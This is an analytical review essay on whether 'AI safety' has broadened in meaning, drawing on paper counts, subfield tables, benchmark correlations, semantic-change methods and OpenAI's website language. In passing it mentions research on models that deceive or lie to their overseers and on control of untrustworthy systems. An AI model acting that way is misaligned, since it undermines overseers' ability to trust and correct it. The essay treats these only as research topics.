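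The third case is a set of real papers, found by Silva and Oduro, showing that methods for removing toxic language from AI systems harm speakers of African American English. ETO's definition includes this research as work on undesired bias. Roytburg and Miller would call such a paper ethics if it matched only "racial bias", and mixed if it also matched "safety filters". Under Silva and Oduro's own rules, it usually counts as ethics, even though a safety measure causes the harm.

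Silva and Oduro recognise that their rules partly produce this result, so they also examined the words that researchers used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, or of safety and ethics together. This count relies on a language model's reading of the abstracts, but not on how the papers were classified. It suggests that researchers who study racial bias have mostly not adopted the language of safety, at least at these conferences. For racial bias, the broadening of "AI safety" is clearer in definitions such as ETO's than in what researchers write.

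### Definition, denominator and error

Despite their different definitions, the three counts arrive at almost the same share of safety papers.

| Count | Definition of safety | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2019–2024 | broad | about 56,000 | about 1.85 million | about 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | includes robustness and explainability | 2,874 | 102,329 | 2.8% |
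| Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | highly capable systems | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |

The agreement is a coincidence. A share depends on the definition, the denominator, and the classifier's mistakes, and differences in one can cancel differences in another.

The denominators differ widely. ETO divides by all AI articles, including applications in medicine and industry. Silva and Oduro divide by the main programmes of ten conferences, where research on the most capable models is much more common. More than half of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection come from language-processing venues, and the collection includes workshops and demonstrations.

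The choice of conferences can change the measured share of safety and ethics papers even when it barely changes the total number of papers collected. Roytburg and Miller's three specialist conferences supplied 1.6% of their collection but 23% of the safety and ethics papers they kept. Excluding those conferences lowers the combined share of safety and ethics from 6.3% to 4.9%.

Missing conferences can also create a false trend. In the published version of their study, Roytburg and Miller count 1,871 safety and ethics papers in 2024 and 1,275 in 2025, but the 2025 count leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings were not yet in the databases they used. Silva and Oduro's collection has 8,616 papers from those two conferences in 2025.

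Classifier error is harder to see, but the matched papers can help detect it. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety is mostly wider than Silva and Oduro's, so their collection should contain most of the papers that Silva and Oduro call safety. The safety column of the comparison adds up to about 678 papers, or 21% of the 3,172 that Silva and Oduro's first stage labelled as safety. The missing proceedings from 2025 account for perhaps 700 papers of the gap, and unmatched titles account for some of the rest. Roytburg and Miller's method still seems to have missed a large part of the safety literature.

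The keywords are the most likely cause. The list has "AI robustness" but not "robustness", and "AI alignment research" but not "alignment", so a paper on aligning language models is included only if it uses another listed term. Only 5.6% of ICML papers matched any of the 216 keywords, and the model was never given the rest, so it could not recover relevant papers that the keywords missed.

When two sets of labels cover the same papers, the denominator can't explain a difference between their counts, but the definitions and labelling errors both can. To separate these two effects, people could label one random sample of papers twice, once under each written definition. The difference between the two human counts would show the effect of the definition, and the difference between the human and program labels under the same definition would show the error.

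## What safety papers are about and who writes them

Because Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, their data can help to answer a more specific question than how much safety research there is, namely whether work on catastrophe has shrunk within it. Applied to research papers, the complaint about dilution is an argument with three premises:

1. Research on AI safety began with catastrophic risk.
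2. Catastrophic risk now makes up a smaller share of that research.
3. The share fell because people started using "AI safety" for other things.

The premise about the cause matters most, because a share can fall for many reasons and the complaint holds only if the wider use of the phrase explains the fall.

### Where the research began

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) is based on a table of 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as the founding of an institute, a milestone paper, a grant or a law. One group, "foundations and strategy", covers philosophical work on global risks, the mathematics of idealised agents, teaching machines human values, and forecasting. This group makes up 67% of the events up to 2013 and 6% of those since 2024.

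The number of events on the old topics stayed roughly steady, though their share fell from two thirds to 6%. Not counting grants, they made up six of nine events in the early period and about five of 82 in the late one. These counts are approximate because the compiler recorded recent years in much more detail. Technical research, which grew to about 60% of events, also includes work on models that deceive people and on keeping control of systems nobody can trust. Much of the change was from philosophy to experiments, and the experiments are often about catastrophe too.

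The table is good evidence that one community began with catastrophic risk. But it starts in 2005 with the opening of the Future of Humanity Institute, a philosophical centre at Oxford, and largely follows the people and money that came after. Rodd's 1995 engineering paper on safe AI is too early to appear in it.

### Subfields

Silva and Oduro assigned one main subfield to each of their 2,182 confirmed safety papers. The makers of the AI Safety Research Tracker, described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, did the same for 2,328 papers. The table lists the largest subfields and those most obviously about catastrophe.

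| Subfield | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
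| Scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks people struggle to judge) | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Agent foundations (the theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making) | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation (testing whether a model could help with, say, weapons) | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do) | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
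| Biorisk | 1 (0.05%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Silva and Oduro point to the last four rows, which total 28 papers, or 1.3%. They conclude that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. In the Tracker, the same four subfields have 101 papers, or 4.3%.

Part of the difference may come from the years covered, because 2026 makes up 43% of the Tracker's papers and is missing from the other count. Part may also come from the subfields, because Silva and Oduro have a separate one for general tests of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, and the Tracker does not. Some papers of that kind may be in the Tracker's row for dangerous capabilities, which accounts for 44 of the 73 extra papers.

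Both totals probably understate how much of the research concerns catastrophe, because they count each paper only under its main subfield. For example, a paper that uses interpretability to catch a model lying to its overseers is counted only as interpretability. Many other interpretability papers may have no connection with catastrophe, and the subfield labels do not separate the two kinds.

Dangerous-capability evaluation and scheming are small subfields because they are new, so their size does not show that research on catastrophic risk has declined. According to the Tracker's makers, both came "essentially from zero" after the early years.

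Agent foundations, one of the oldest lines of work on catastrophic risk, is a better candidate. Its share of Silva and Oduro's safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But that was six of 34 papers in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025. The total for all six years is 37, which leaves about 23 for the four years in between, or roughly six a year. So the conferences accepted about the same number of agent foundations papers each year, and the share fell because the rest of safety research grew.

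*A genealogy of AI safety* notes that the subfield's name, "agent foundations", barely appears in preprints before 2024, because the work is older than the name. A chart of how often the name appears could therefore rise over the same years in which Silva and Oduro's share fell.

### Two pictures of 2020

The two counts also differ for the early years. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, grouped with a few papers on monitoring, already made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and fell to 32.5% by 2025.

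Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline papers probably explain much of this. The rules exclude attacks on narrow image models, which were a large part of robustness research in 2020, but include interpretability research on toy models. Silva and Oduro also collected papers from three language-processing conferences, where researchers were already studying what language models had learned.

Only 34 of the papers are from 2020, so inclusion rules have a large effect on that year's shares. About 19 of the 34 are on interpretability or monitoring. If Silva and Oduro had accepted 20 more papers on attacks against image classifiers, robustness would have been the largest topic that year, and agent foundations would have started at 11% instead of 17.6%. A single paper changes a share by about three percentage points in 2020 and by less than a tenth of a point in 2025. Silva and Oduro mark the 2020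 shares as unstable.

The two counts give nearly the same number of safety papers, but their results for subfields differ, which suggests that the two sets of papers are less similar than the totals.

### Who writes the papers

If newcomers brought a wider meaning of "AI safety" with them, the people writing safety papers should have changed. The Tracker checked this by searching each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a backer on the list, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

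Nine papers are a poor baseline, so it is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years together. About 600 papers from all years have a backer, and 150 of them are from 2026. That leaves about 450 of the roughly 1,300 earlier papers, or about a third. The share in 2026 was about half that. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result much if the misses are similar across years.

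The number of papers backed by the established organisations still rose thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, but most of the growth came from people outside them. This could mean that the term was diluted, or that the original community persuaded other researchers to work on its problem. Knowing who paid for a paper does not show which explanation is right, especially since the list of organisations includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose researchers work on many things besides catastrophic risk.

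In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former trader gives his impression that most of the papers in his database are not substantive. He also thinks that most authors want to publish novel work that other academics will cite, and that such work does little to lower the odds of catastrophe. He did not count anything to support these views.

An earlier project, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), tried to sort papers by motive. It covers work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and excludes any paper that somebody would probably have written without that concern. In the comments, a robustness researcher objected that the compilers had included DeepMind's papers on robustness but left out nearly identical work by students elsewhere. He thought that judging motives had led them to rely on an institution's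 reputation. One of the compilers replied that he would drop most of the DeepMind papers too. Both men accepted transformative AI as the concern but disagreed about whether some of the best-known robustness research belonged.

### Whether "safety" has absorbed social harms

Silva and Oduro found that 246 of their 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) mention harm to people, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The share of safety papers that do so barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. It should have grown steadily if researchers had come to use "AI safety" for bias and discrimination.

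The level is low partly because of the definitions. Silva and Oduro put most papers on social bias in the ethics class, and their measure of harm leaves out catastrophic risk. For example, an abstract that mentions only the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic does not count as mentioning harm to people. The flat trend is more informative because the definitions were the same every year.

Researchers' choice of words shows the same pattern. Only 8.8% of safety papers use any ethics vocabulary. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 245 describe the harm in the language of ethics, three at least partly in the language of safety, and six in neither. A second language model labelled 11 of these papers differently, and a human reader agreed with the original label in all 11 cases.

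About 79 of the papers on race study language models or other generative AI. The number rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025, so most appeared when the term "AI safety" was already fashionable. They could have called racism in chatbots a safety problem, but 76 of the 79 use the language of ethics. One of the few exceptions is an essay on community-based road safety, which argues from outside the field that AI safety should include more.

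This evidence comes only from papers that the first stage classed as safety or ethics. It also covers only race, so researchers who study other social harms may have adopted the word more readily.

Silva and Oduro's complaint is the opposite of Yudkowsky's. They interpret the lack of safety research on harm to Black people as a sign of whose suffering the field takes seriously. This lack is also evidence against the idea that research on discrimination has displaced work on catastrophe in safety papers, at least at these ten conferences.

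Their data suggest another cause for the fall in agent foundations' share. The fastest-growing subfields, such as red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, grew with the deployment of chat models, which gave researchers systems they could attack, train and measure. People working on the theory of ideal agents got nothing comparable. On this explanation, agent foundations would have lost share even if nobody had used "AI safety" in a wider sense.

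### What conference counts leave out

Much writing about catastrophic risk has never appeared at a conference. For 2020, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists 82 technical papers in traditional formats, and 161 items when blog posts and other web content are included. Silva and Oduro count 34 safety papers for that year, even though they did not require the papers' authors to be motivated by transformative AI.

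The trends would hold if conferences missed the same fraction of every topic each year, but conferences probably miss a larger fraction of agent foundations research than of red-teaming research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the centre of agent foundations research, kept most of its work private, and its only papers in the database for 2020 had been available as preprints for years.

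If the work moved from conferences to forums after 2020, some of the fall at conferences is a change of venue, but the trend changes little if the work was mostly on forums all along. The database contains a possible sign of such a move just before then. Technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the total from all organisations, including web content, rose from 125 to 161. The compilers could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions. A typical blog post is also a smaller piece of research than a typical paper.

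These counts also select papers by topic rather than by wording, and this limitation matters more for measuring dilution. Suppose the abstract of a paper on filtering racist comments describes the work as a contribution to AI safety. Silva and Oduro's rules will usually exclude the paper from the safety total, although the complaint about dilution concerns exactly this kind of use.

One remedy would be to search the abstracts of all 55,794 papers in the Tracker for "AI safety" and count the matches in each of the four classes each year. A growing proportion in the ethics, reliability and general classes would be direct evidence of broadening. If most matches stayed in the safety class, they would still need to be read, because a paper there could use the phrase for something other than catastrophe.

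### Safety scores and general ability

Silva and Oduro report that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already examined what such metrics measure by testing whether a model's general ability predicts its safety score. The title is their term for presenting improvements in ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the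 models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. The Spearman correlation is 100% when two rankings match and −100% when one reverses the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in that two neighbours are swapped, it is 90%. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

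| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for experiments on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
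| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. On the benchmarks in the last two rows, more capable models score worse, because they flatter users more and know more that could help someone build a weapon.

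Bias benchmarks mostly measure something separate from ability, although people worried about catastrophe tend to regard bias work as outside AI safety. Benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for scalable oversight, which the same people favour, mostly track ability. These results do not fit the usual complaint about dilution, since by this measure the work most likely to be mislabelled as safety research is capability research.

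The case against scalable oversight is weaker than it looks from the numbers. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers use to study whether a weaker judge can get correct answers out of a stronger system. The model's own score on the test was never meant to measure oversight. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations fail to separate oversight from ability, and that researchers who promise to hold the model constant tend not to do so once a benchmark becomes popular.

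The correlation also depends on which score is used. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, has a correlation of −37.3% on its ambiguous questions and 76.8% on those that contain enough information to answer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second score as a measure of safety.

They also offer three explanations for safetywashing: work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety by default, companies want good publicity, and academics want grants. These are plausible, but correlations between benchmarks cannot test them. The first is consistent with the dispute over DeepMind's robustness papers.

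Later studies have made correlations of this kind look less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says whether the behaviour was unsafe. R-Judge can look like a test of ability or not, depending on which score is reported. Its main score, F1, has a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but its specificity, the fraction of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, has a correlation of only 0.16.

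Another flaw of F1 is that a program can outscore some real models by answering "unsafe" every time. F1 combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label, and this program has perfect recall and a precision equal to π, the fraction of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score.

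The choice of models matters as much. The correlation between specificity and general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models tested and 0.16 among twenty. An apparent trade-off between scores on R-Judge and on a benchmark of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which is better, but a newer selection could still change some of their results.

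*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and compares those meant to measure the same thing. Benchmarks for the same ability tend to rank models in a similar order, but this is not true of benchmarks for the same safety concept, so a model that does well on one safety benchmark may do badly on another with the same label. The study does not treat this as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a single safety concept may cover several things that vary independently.

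## Changes of meaning in running text, with OpenAI as the main case

The word "policy" appears 143 times in the articles that OpenAI put on its website in 2017 and 122 times in those from 2024. The counts are similar, so they don't show that the word's main meaning changed. In 2017 it mostly appeared in phrases such as "policy gradient", because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. By 2024 it was appearing in "usage policy" and "safety policy". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of how OpenAI writes about ethics and safety, found this change by looking at the words next to "policy".

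### Measuring how far a word moves

A word's meaning can narrow as well as broaden. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives "moon", which once referred mainly to the Earth's satellite, as an example of broadening, and "queen", which once meant any wife or woman, as an example of narrowing.

Computational methods assume that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, divided large collections of text by decade. For each word in each decade, they recorded the words within four places on either side and condensed that record into a list of numbers, called a vector. The distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

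Each decade's vectors have their own arbitrary coordinate system, so vectors from different decades can't be compared directly. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotated each decade's vectors to fit the next decade's as closely as possible. They could then measure how far a word had moved and see which words it had moved towards. "Broadcast", for example, moved from near "scatter" and "seed" to near "transmit" and "radio".

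They tested three ways of building vectors on 28 well-documented changes. The method that did best on a collection of about 850 billion English words got the direction of every change right. On a cleaner collection of about 410 million words, the same method got 87.5% right, and only half of the changes it measured were statistically significant. The 424 web articles that Wilfley and colleagues collected would be a tiny fraction of even the smaller collection.

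A word can also seem to change meaning when it hasn't. Hamilton and colleagues found that "romance" seemed to shift because some of the scanned novels carried advertisements on their covers. "Male" shifted because people began to use it in discussions of gender equality, although its meaning stayed the same. The same could easily happen to "AI safety". Since ChatGPT came out, writers on almost any AI subject have mentioned chatbots more often, so the phrase would appear near different words even if people still meant the same thing by it.

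Some apparent change in meaning is noise. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) shuffled a century of English fiction so that each "decade" held an even mix of text from all the real ones. No word can change its meaning between such decades, yet the measured change was still well above zero. Rarer words also appeared to change more in both versions, with a correlation between frequency and measured change of −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed a law that frequent words change more slowly, but Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the method produced most of this pattern.

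This is a serious problem for studies of "AI safety", a term that was rare until recently. Azmi and colleagues found only 10 documents for 2017. A vector built from so few sentences would be noisy enough that it would probably be far from the 2024 vector even if the term's meaning had not changed.

### Measuring how widely the uses spread

The distance a word moves does not show whether it has swapped one meaning for another or added a new one. Broadening is measured by how much a word's uses differ from one another within a single period. Psychologists borrowed such a measure from earlier computational work on word meaning and used it to test concept creep, a theory that Fearnley and Habli later applied to safety.

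Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019, *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*) examined five words in the abstracts of psychology journals: addiction, bullying, harassment, prejudice and trauma. For each word in each decade from the 1980s, they sampled 50 sentences, made a vector for each sentence from the words around the target word, and averaged the similarity of all pairs of vectors. A lower average indicates a broader meaning. They repeated the sampling ten times to reduce noise.

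Later work turns the similarity into a distance. If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of *n* uses, the breadth *B* is the average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs. For example, if the distances between three uses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their breadth is 0.4.

This measure does not depend on how often a word is used. If people start using a word ten times as often for the same thing, there are many more pairs, but the average distance between them stays the same. Of the five words, "trauma" rose fastest in frequency, but its breadth hardly changed. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" broadened from the 1990s. The nearest neighbours of "addiction", for example, changed from drugs and narcotics to gaming, the internet and smartphones. "Prejudice" narrowed a little. Vylomova and colleagues suggested "safety" as one of the concepts to test next.

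*Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) used different vectors and again found that most of the five concepts had broadened, and that most had also come to refer to milder things.

These results need a control, because texts of any kind may become more varied over time. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) measured the breadth of "mental health" and "mental illness" along with "perception", a neutral word that they did not expect to broaden. They used a pretrained sentence model, so they did not need a huge corpus to train their own vectors. All three terms broadened in psychology abstracts, so some of the increase for the two mental health terms probably has nothing to do with their meaning. In general American English, "perception" broadened while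 "mental health" narrowed.

Even a well-controlled measure of breadth does not measure dilution. Suppose that "AI safety" has only two senses, catastrophic and other. Two uses in the same sense are 0.2 apart on average, and two uses in different senses are 0.6 apart. If a share *p* of the uses are catastrophic, the chance that a random pair mixes the senses is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the breadth is

*B* = 0.2 + 0.4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

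The breadth is 0.33 when 80% of uses are catastrophic, 0.40 when half are, and 0.33 again when 20% are. Comparing only the first and last periods would show no change in breadth, although the catastrophic share had fallen by three quarters. The average vector would have moved a long way, so using both measures would reveal a change.

Sorting the uses into groups comes closer to measuring dilution directly. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) groups a word's uses into types and tracks each type's share by decade. One type of use of "coach" gradually became less common as technology changed, while "disk" broadened. If one of the types for "AI safety" matched the catastrophic sense, its share would be an estimate of *c*/*N*. But a program forms the groups from similarities between contexts, so they may not match the distinction people are arguing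 about.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues used simpler tools to study OpenAI. They collected articles from December 2015 to July 2025 on the news and research pages of its website, along with 180 publications that OpenAI wrote alone or with others. They counted "safe", "safety" and "safely" together for each year. On the website, these words appear 13 times in 2016, 121 times in 2019 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" peaks at seven mentions, also in 2024.

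They also extracted the two-word and three-word phrases in which "safety" occurs.

| Period | Mentions of safe or safety | Mentions of ethics | Phrases from the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 59 | 0 | "concrete safety problem", "people safety" |
| 2019 | 121 | 2 | "safety gym environment", "safety policy", "safety requirement" |
| 2020–2022 | 115 | 3 | "safety bounty", "safety incident" |
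| 2023–2024 | 1,071 | 8 | "safety risk", "safety security committee" |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 3 | "safety check", "safety testing" |

They had removed common words such as "and" beforehand, so "safety security committee" is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

Wilfley and colleagues interpret these phrases as a move from scattered remarks to the language of procedure, compliance and evaluation. They argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment at the expense of questions about justice and society, and they call this ethics-washing. Like Silva and Oduro, they worry that safety has crowded out social concerns rather than been diluted by them.

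The sequence of phrases is their most useful evidence on meaning. It suggests that OpenAI has come to use "safety" for a set of routines, but it does not show which harms the routines address. A "safety check" could test whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether it uses rude language.

The yearly counts are harder to interpret because Wilfley and colleagues do not divide them by the amount of text. If the website had gained 25,000 words in 2016 and 1.3 million in 2024, then 13 mentions in 2016 and 687 in 2024 would be the same rate, about one in every 1,900 words. Vylomova and Haslam avoid this problem by dividing each year's count by the total number of words.

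Comparing words with one another avoids part of the problem because the length of the text cancels out. Wilfley and colleagues list yearly counts for nine terms. Excluding "policy", whose meaning changed, mentions of the seven terms other than "safety" rose from 27 in 2021 to 548 in 2024, a factor of 20, while mentions of "safety" rose from 24 to 687, a factor of 29. "Safety" therefore went from 47% to 56% of mentions of the eight terms, but it had been 73% in 2019. Most of its rise after 2021 is shared with words like "risk" and "responsible". OpenAI may simply have published more, or all these words may have become more common together. Wilfley and colleagues have released their code, so adding a total word count for each year should be easy.

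The 2019 peak is partly due to the name of Safety Gym, a software package OpenAI released that year for testing whether a system can learn a task without breaking safety constraints. Articles about the package repeat its name, so a few announcements can raise the count for a whole year. The count then fell to 27 in 2020, slightly below the 30 of 2018. The Safety Gym mentions are relevant hits, because the package deals with safe exploration, one of the original problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But they do not show that OpenAI was four times as interested in safety in 2019 as in 2018.

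Counting articles would reduce this kind of distortion. The study gives article counts only for news articles that OpenAI tagged "Safety": 2 in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. From 2023 to 2024, the number of tagged articles fell while the number of mentions rose by 79%.

OpenAI changes its tags, so today's tags can misrepresent how it classified an article in the past. Wilfley and colleagues found from Internet Archive copies of the website that the 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and is now tagged only "Safety". The tags also don't reliably describe an article's contents. Of 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven use the word "ethics" or a related form in the text.

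The broad search term is a bigger obstacle to measuring dilution, because it counts every use of "safe" and "safety", not only the phrase "AI safety". Mentions in a 2024 article on OpenAI's commitment to child safety count the same as those in an article about losing control of a superhuman system. Wilfley and colleagues also used a language model to group phrases by meaning, and found that reliability, security, governance and transparency overlap heavily on the website. But the model encodes each phrase without the sentence around it, so "safety testing" gets the same vector in 2016 and 2025, and the method cannot detect a change in what the phrase refers to.

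The counts also don't establish that safety absorbed ethics. "Ethics" does not appear on the website before 2019, so there was hardly any ethics vocabulary to absorb. The yearly counts for ethics may be incomplete, because they add up to 16 mentions, while Wilfley and colleagues say that 16 articles use some form of the word, eleven once and five two or three times, which makes at least 21. The word was rare throughout by either total.

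Some form of the word "ethics" appears in 17.2% of OpenAI's publications, compared with 3.8% of web articles. OpenAI and outside partners co-wrote two of the three publications that use it most. The company seems to choose its words to suit the audience, so a collection that shifted from research papers towards product news would contain "ethics" less often even if the company's views stayed the same.

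### Three companies at one moment

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, asked how the language OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use about safety gives the companies authority. They finished collecting 75 documents in July 2025. To find them, they used Google to search each company's website for any of the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and filtered them for relevance. The set has 38 updates (such as posts on new policies), 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

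They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts present power and responsibility. Two of the researchers drew up a list of codes, such as "Mitigation Measures" and "Metaphors", and tested it independently on small batches of documents. One of them then coded the whole set, and the researchers compared the codes across documents to find common patterns. They give no figure for how often the two coders agreed.

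De and colleagues conclude that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but say little about who will answer for actual harm. The companies also present safety as a never-ending process, which gives them some room for failure. These findings concern who has authority over safety, but the quoted documents also contain evidence about which harms the word covers.

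Several senses of "safety" appear side by side. Anthropic writes about chemical, biological and nuclear threats and compares its tests with radiation monitoring at power stations. Google uses the older idea of an accident, giving the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its makers told it to remove visible dirt quickly. The set also includes the transparency report on user content that OpenAI publishes under European law. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any research papers on content moderation, so the companies may have extended "safety" to it mainly on their websites.

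Part of this variety comes from how De and colleagues chose the documents. They deliberately included pages that never mention safety, because they regard trust, transparency and accountability as parts of it. A page on data protection can therefore add to the apparent breadth of "safety" without using the word. The set also includes no earlier period for comparison, and De and colleagues acknowledge the need to track the language over time and analyse it quantitatively.

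### A test for "AI safety" itself

No published study appears to have applied the breadth measures to "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli come closest in subject, but they argue from quotations, not from measurements of a corpus. They also note that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Their examples could show that AI researchers use "safety" more broadly than railway engineers do, but not that AI researchers have changed how they use it.

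The materials for a proper test are available. Researchers would start with dated texts that contain the exact phrase, such as conference abstracts, company posts and forum essays. They would use archived copies where possible and exclude names like "AI Safety Institute", since using a name is little evidence of what the writer thinks safety is.

A study would need to measure each source separately, because the overall mix of meanings can change even if nobody changes how they use the phrase. Suppose that forum writers use it 80 times a year, 90% of the time in the catastrophic sense, and companies use it 20 times, 20% of the time in that sense. The catastrophic share is 76%. Later, forum writers use it 100 times and companies 900 times, and each group's percentage stays the same. The overall share is now 27%, entirely because companies write more. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic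 shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have used the same tools to compare political actors and genres as to compare periods.

For each source and period, the researchers would draw samples of equal size, as Baes and colleagues did, and calculate both the breadth and the movement of the average vector. They would need two controls:

- **A neutral phrase from the same texts**, such as "neural network". If its uses spread out just as much, the texts have become more varied and "AI safety" need not have broadened.
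- **Shuffled dates.** The researchers would assign the sentences to periods at random, many times over, and recalculate. A real change should be larger than nearly all the changes in the shuffled data.

People would still have to read some of the sentences. Each vector represents a whole sentence, so the vectors for an announcement of a new AI safety team and a complaint about AI safety funding may be far apart even if both writers use the term to mean preventing extinction. Two people could label each use in a random sample from each period as catastrophic, other or unclear, and report their agreement as Cohen's kappa. With 400 uses per period, the margin of error on the catastrophic share would be at most about five percentage points, not including the uncertainty from unclear cases.

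An easier check builds on another result in Baes and colleagues' study. Writers of psychology abstracts increasingly put words like "severe" and "serious" before "mental illness", although this later declined. One possible reason for the increase is that the term alone had come to include milder conditions, so people who meant the severe ones had to say so. Krueger's account of "AI existential safety" describes the same response to a wider use of "AI safety". If "AI safety" has been losing its catastrophic sense, writers who still intend that sense should add "existential" or "catastrophic" more often than they used to, and a simple search could count how often they do.

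## News, official documents, books and web searches

Most people who come across the phrase "AI safety" do so in the news, in politics or while searching the web, and rarely in conference papers or on OpenAI's website. Large public records of all three, and of books, can show when attention rose. But somebody has to read the texts to learn which sense people had in mind, and hardly anyone has done this for "AI safety".

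### Risks in the news

No published study appears to have tracked the phrase "AI safety" through a news archive and sorted its uses by meaning. The closest studies classify the risks that journalists write about, whatever words the journalists use.

The clearest month-by-month record comes from Spain. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, used the news database Factiva to collect 2,705 articles that mention AI from six Spanish outlets, dated December 2022 to November 2023. They searched these for *riesgo* ("risk") and found 878 passages about risks from AI. Of these passages, 547 indicated who or what was in danger, and the researchers sorted them by hand into seven groups.

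Risks to civilisation and humanity were the largest group, at 27.7% of statements. Risks to individuals, such as losing a job or being watched, came next at 26.5%. Risks to social groups, which include biased treatment of marginalised communities, made up 10.4%.

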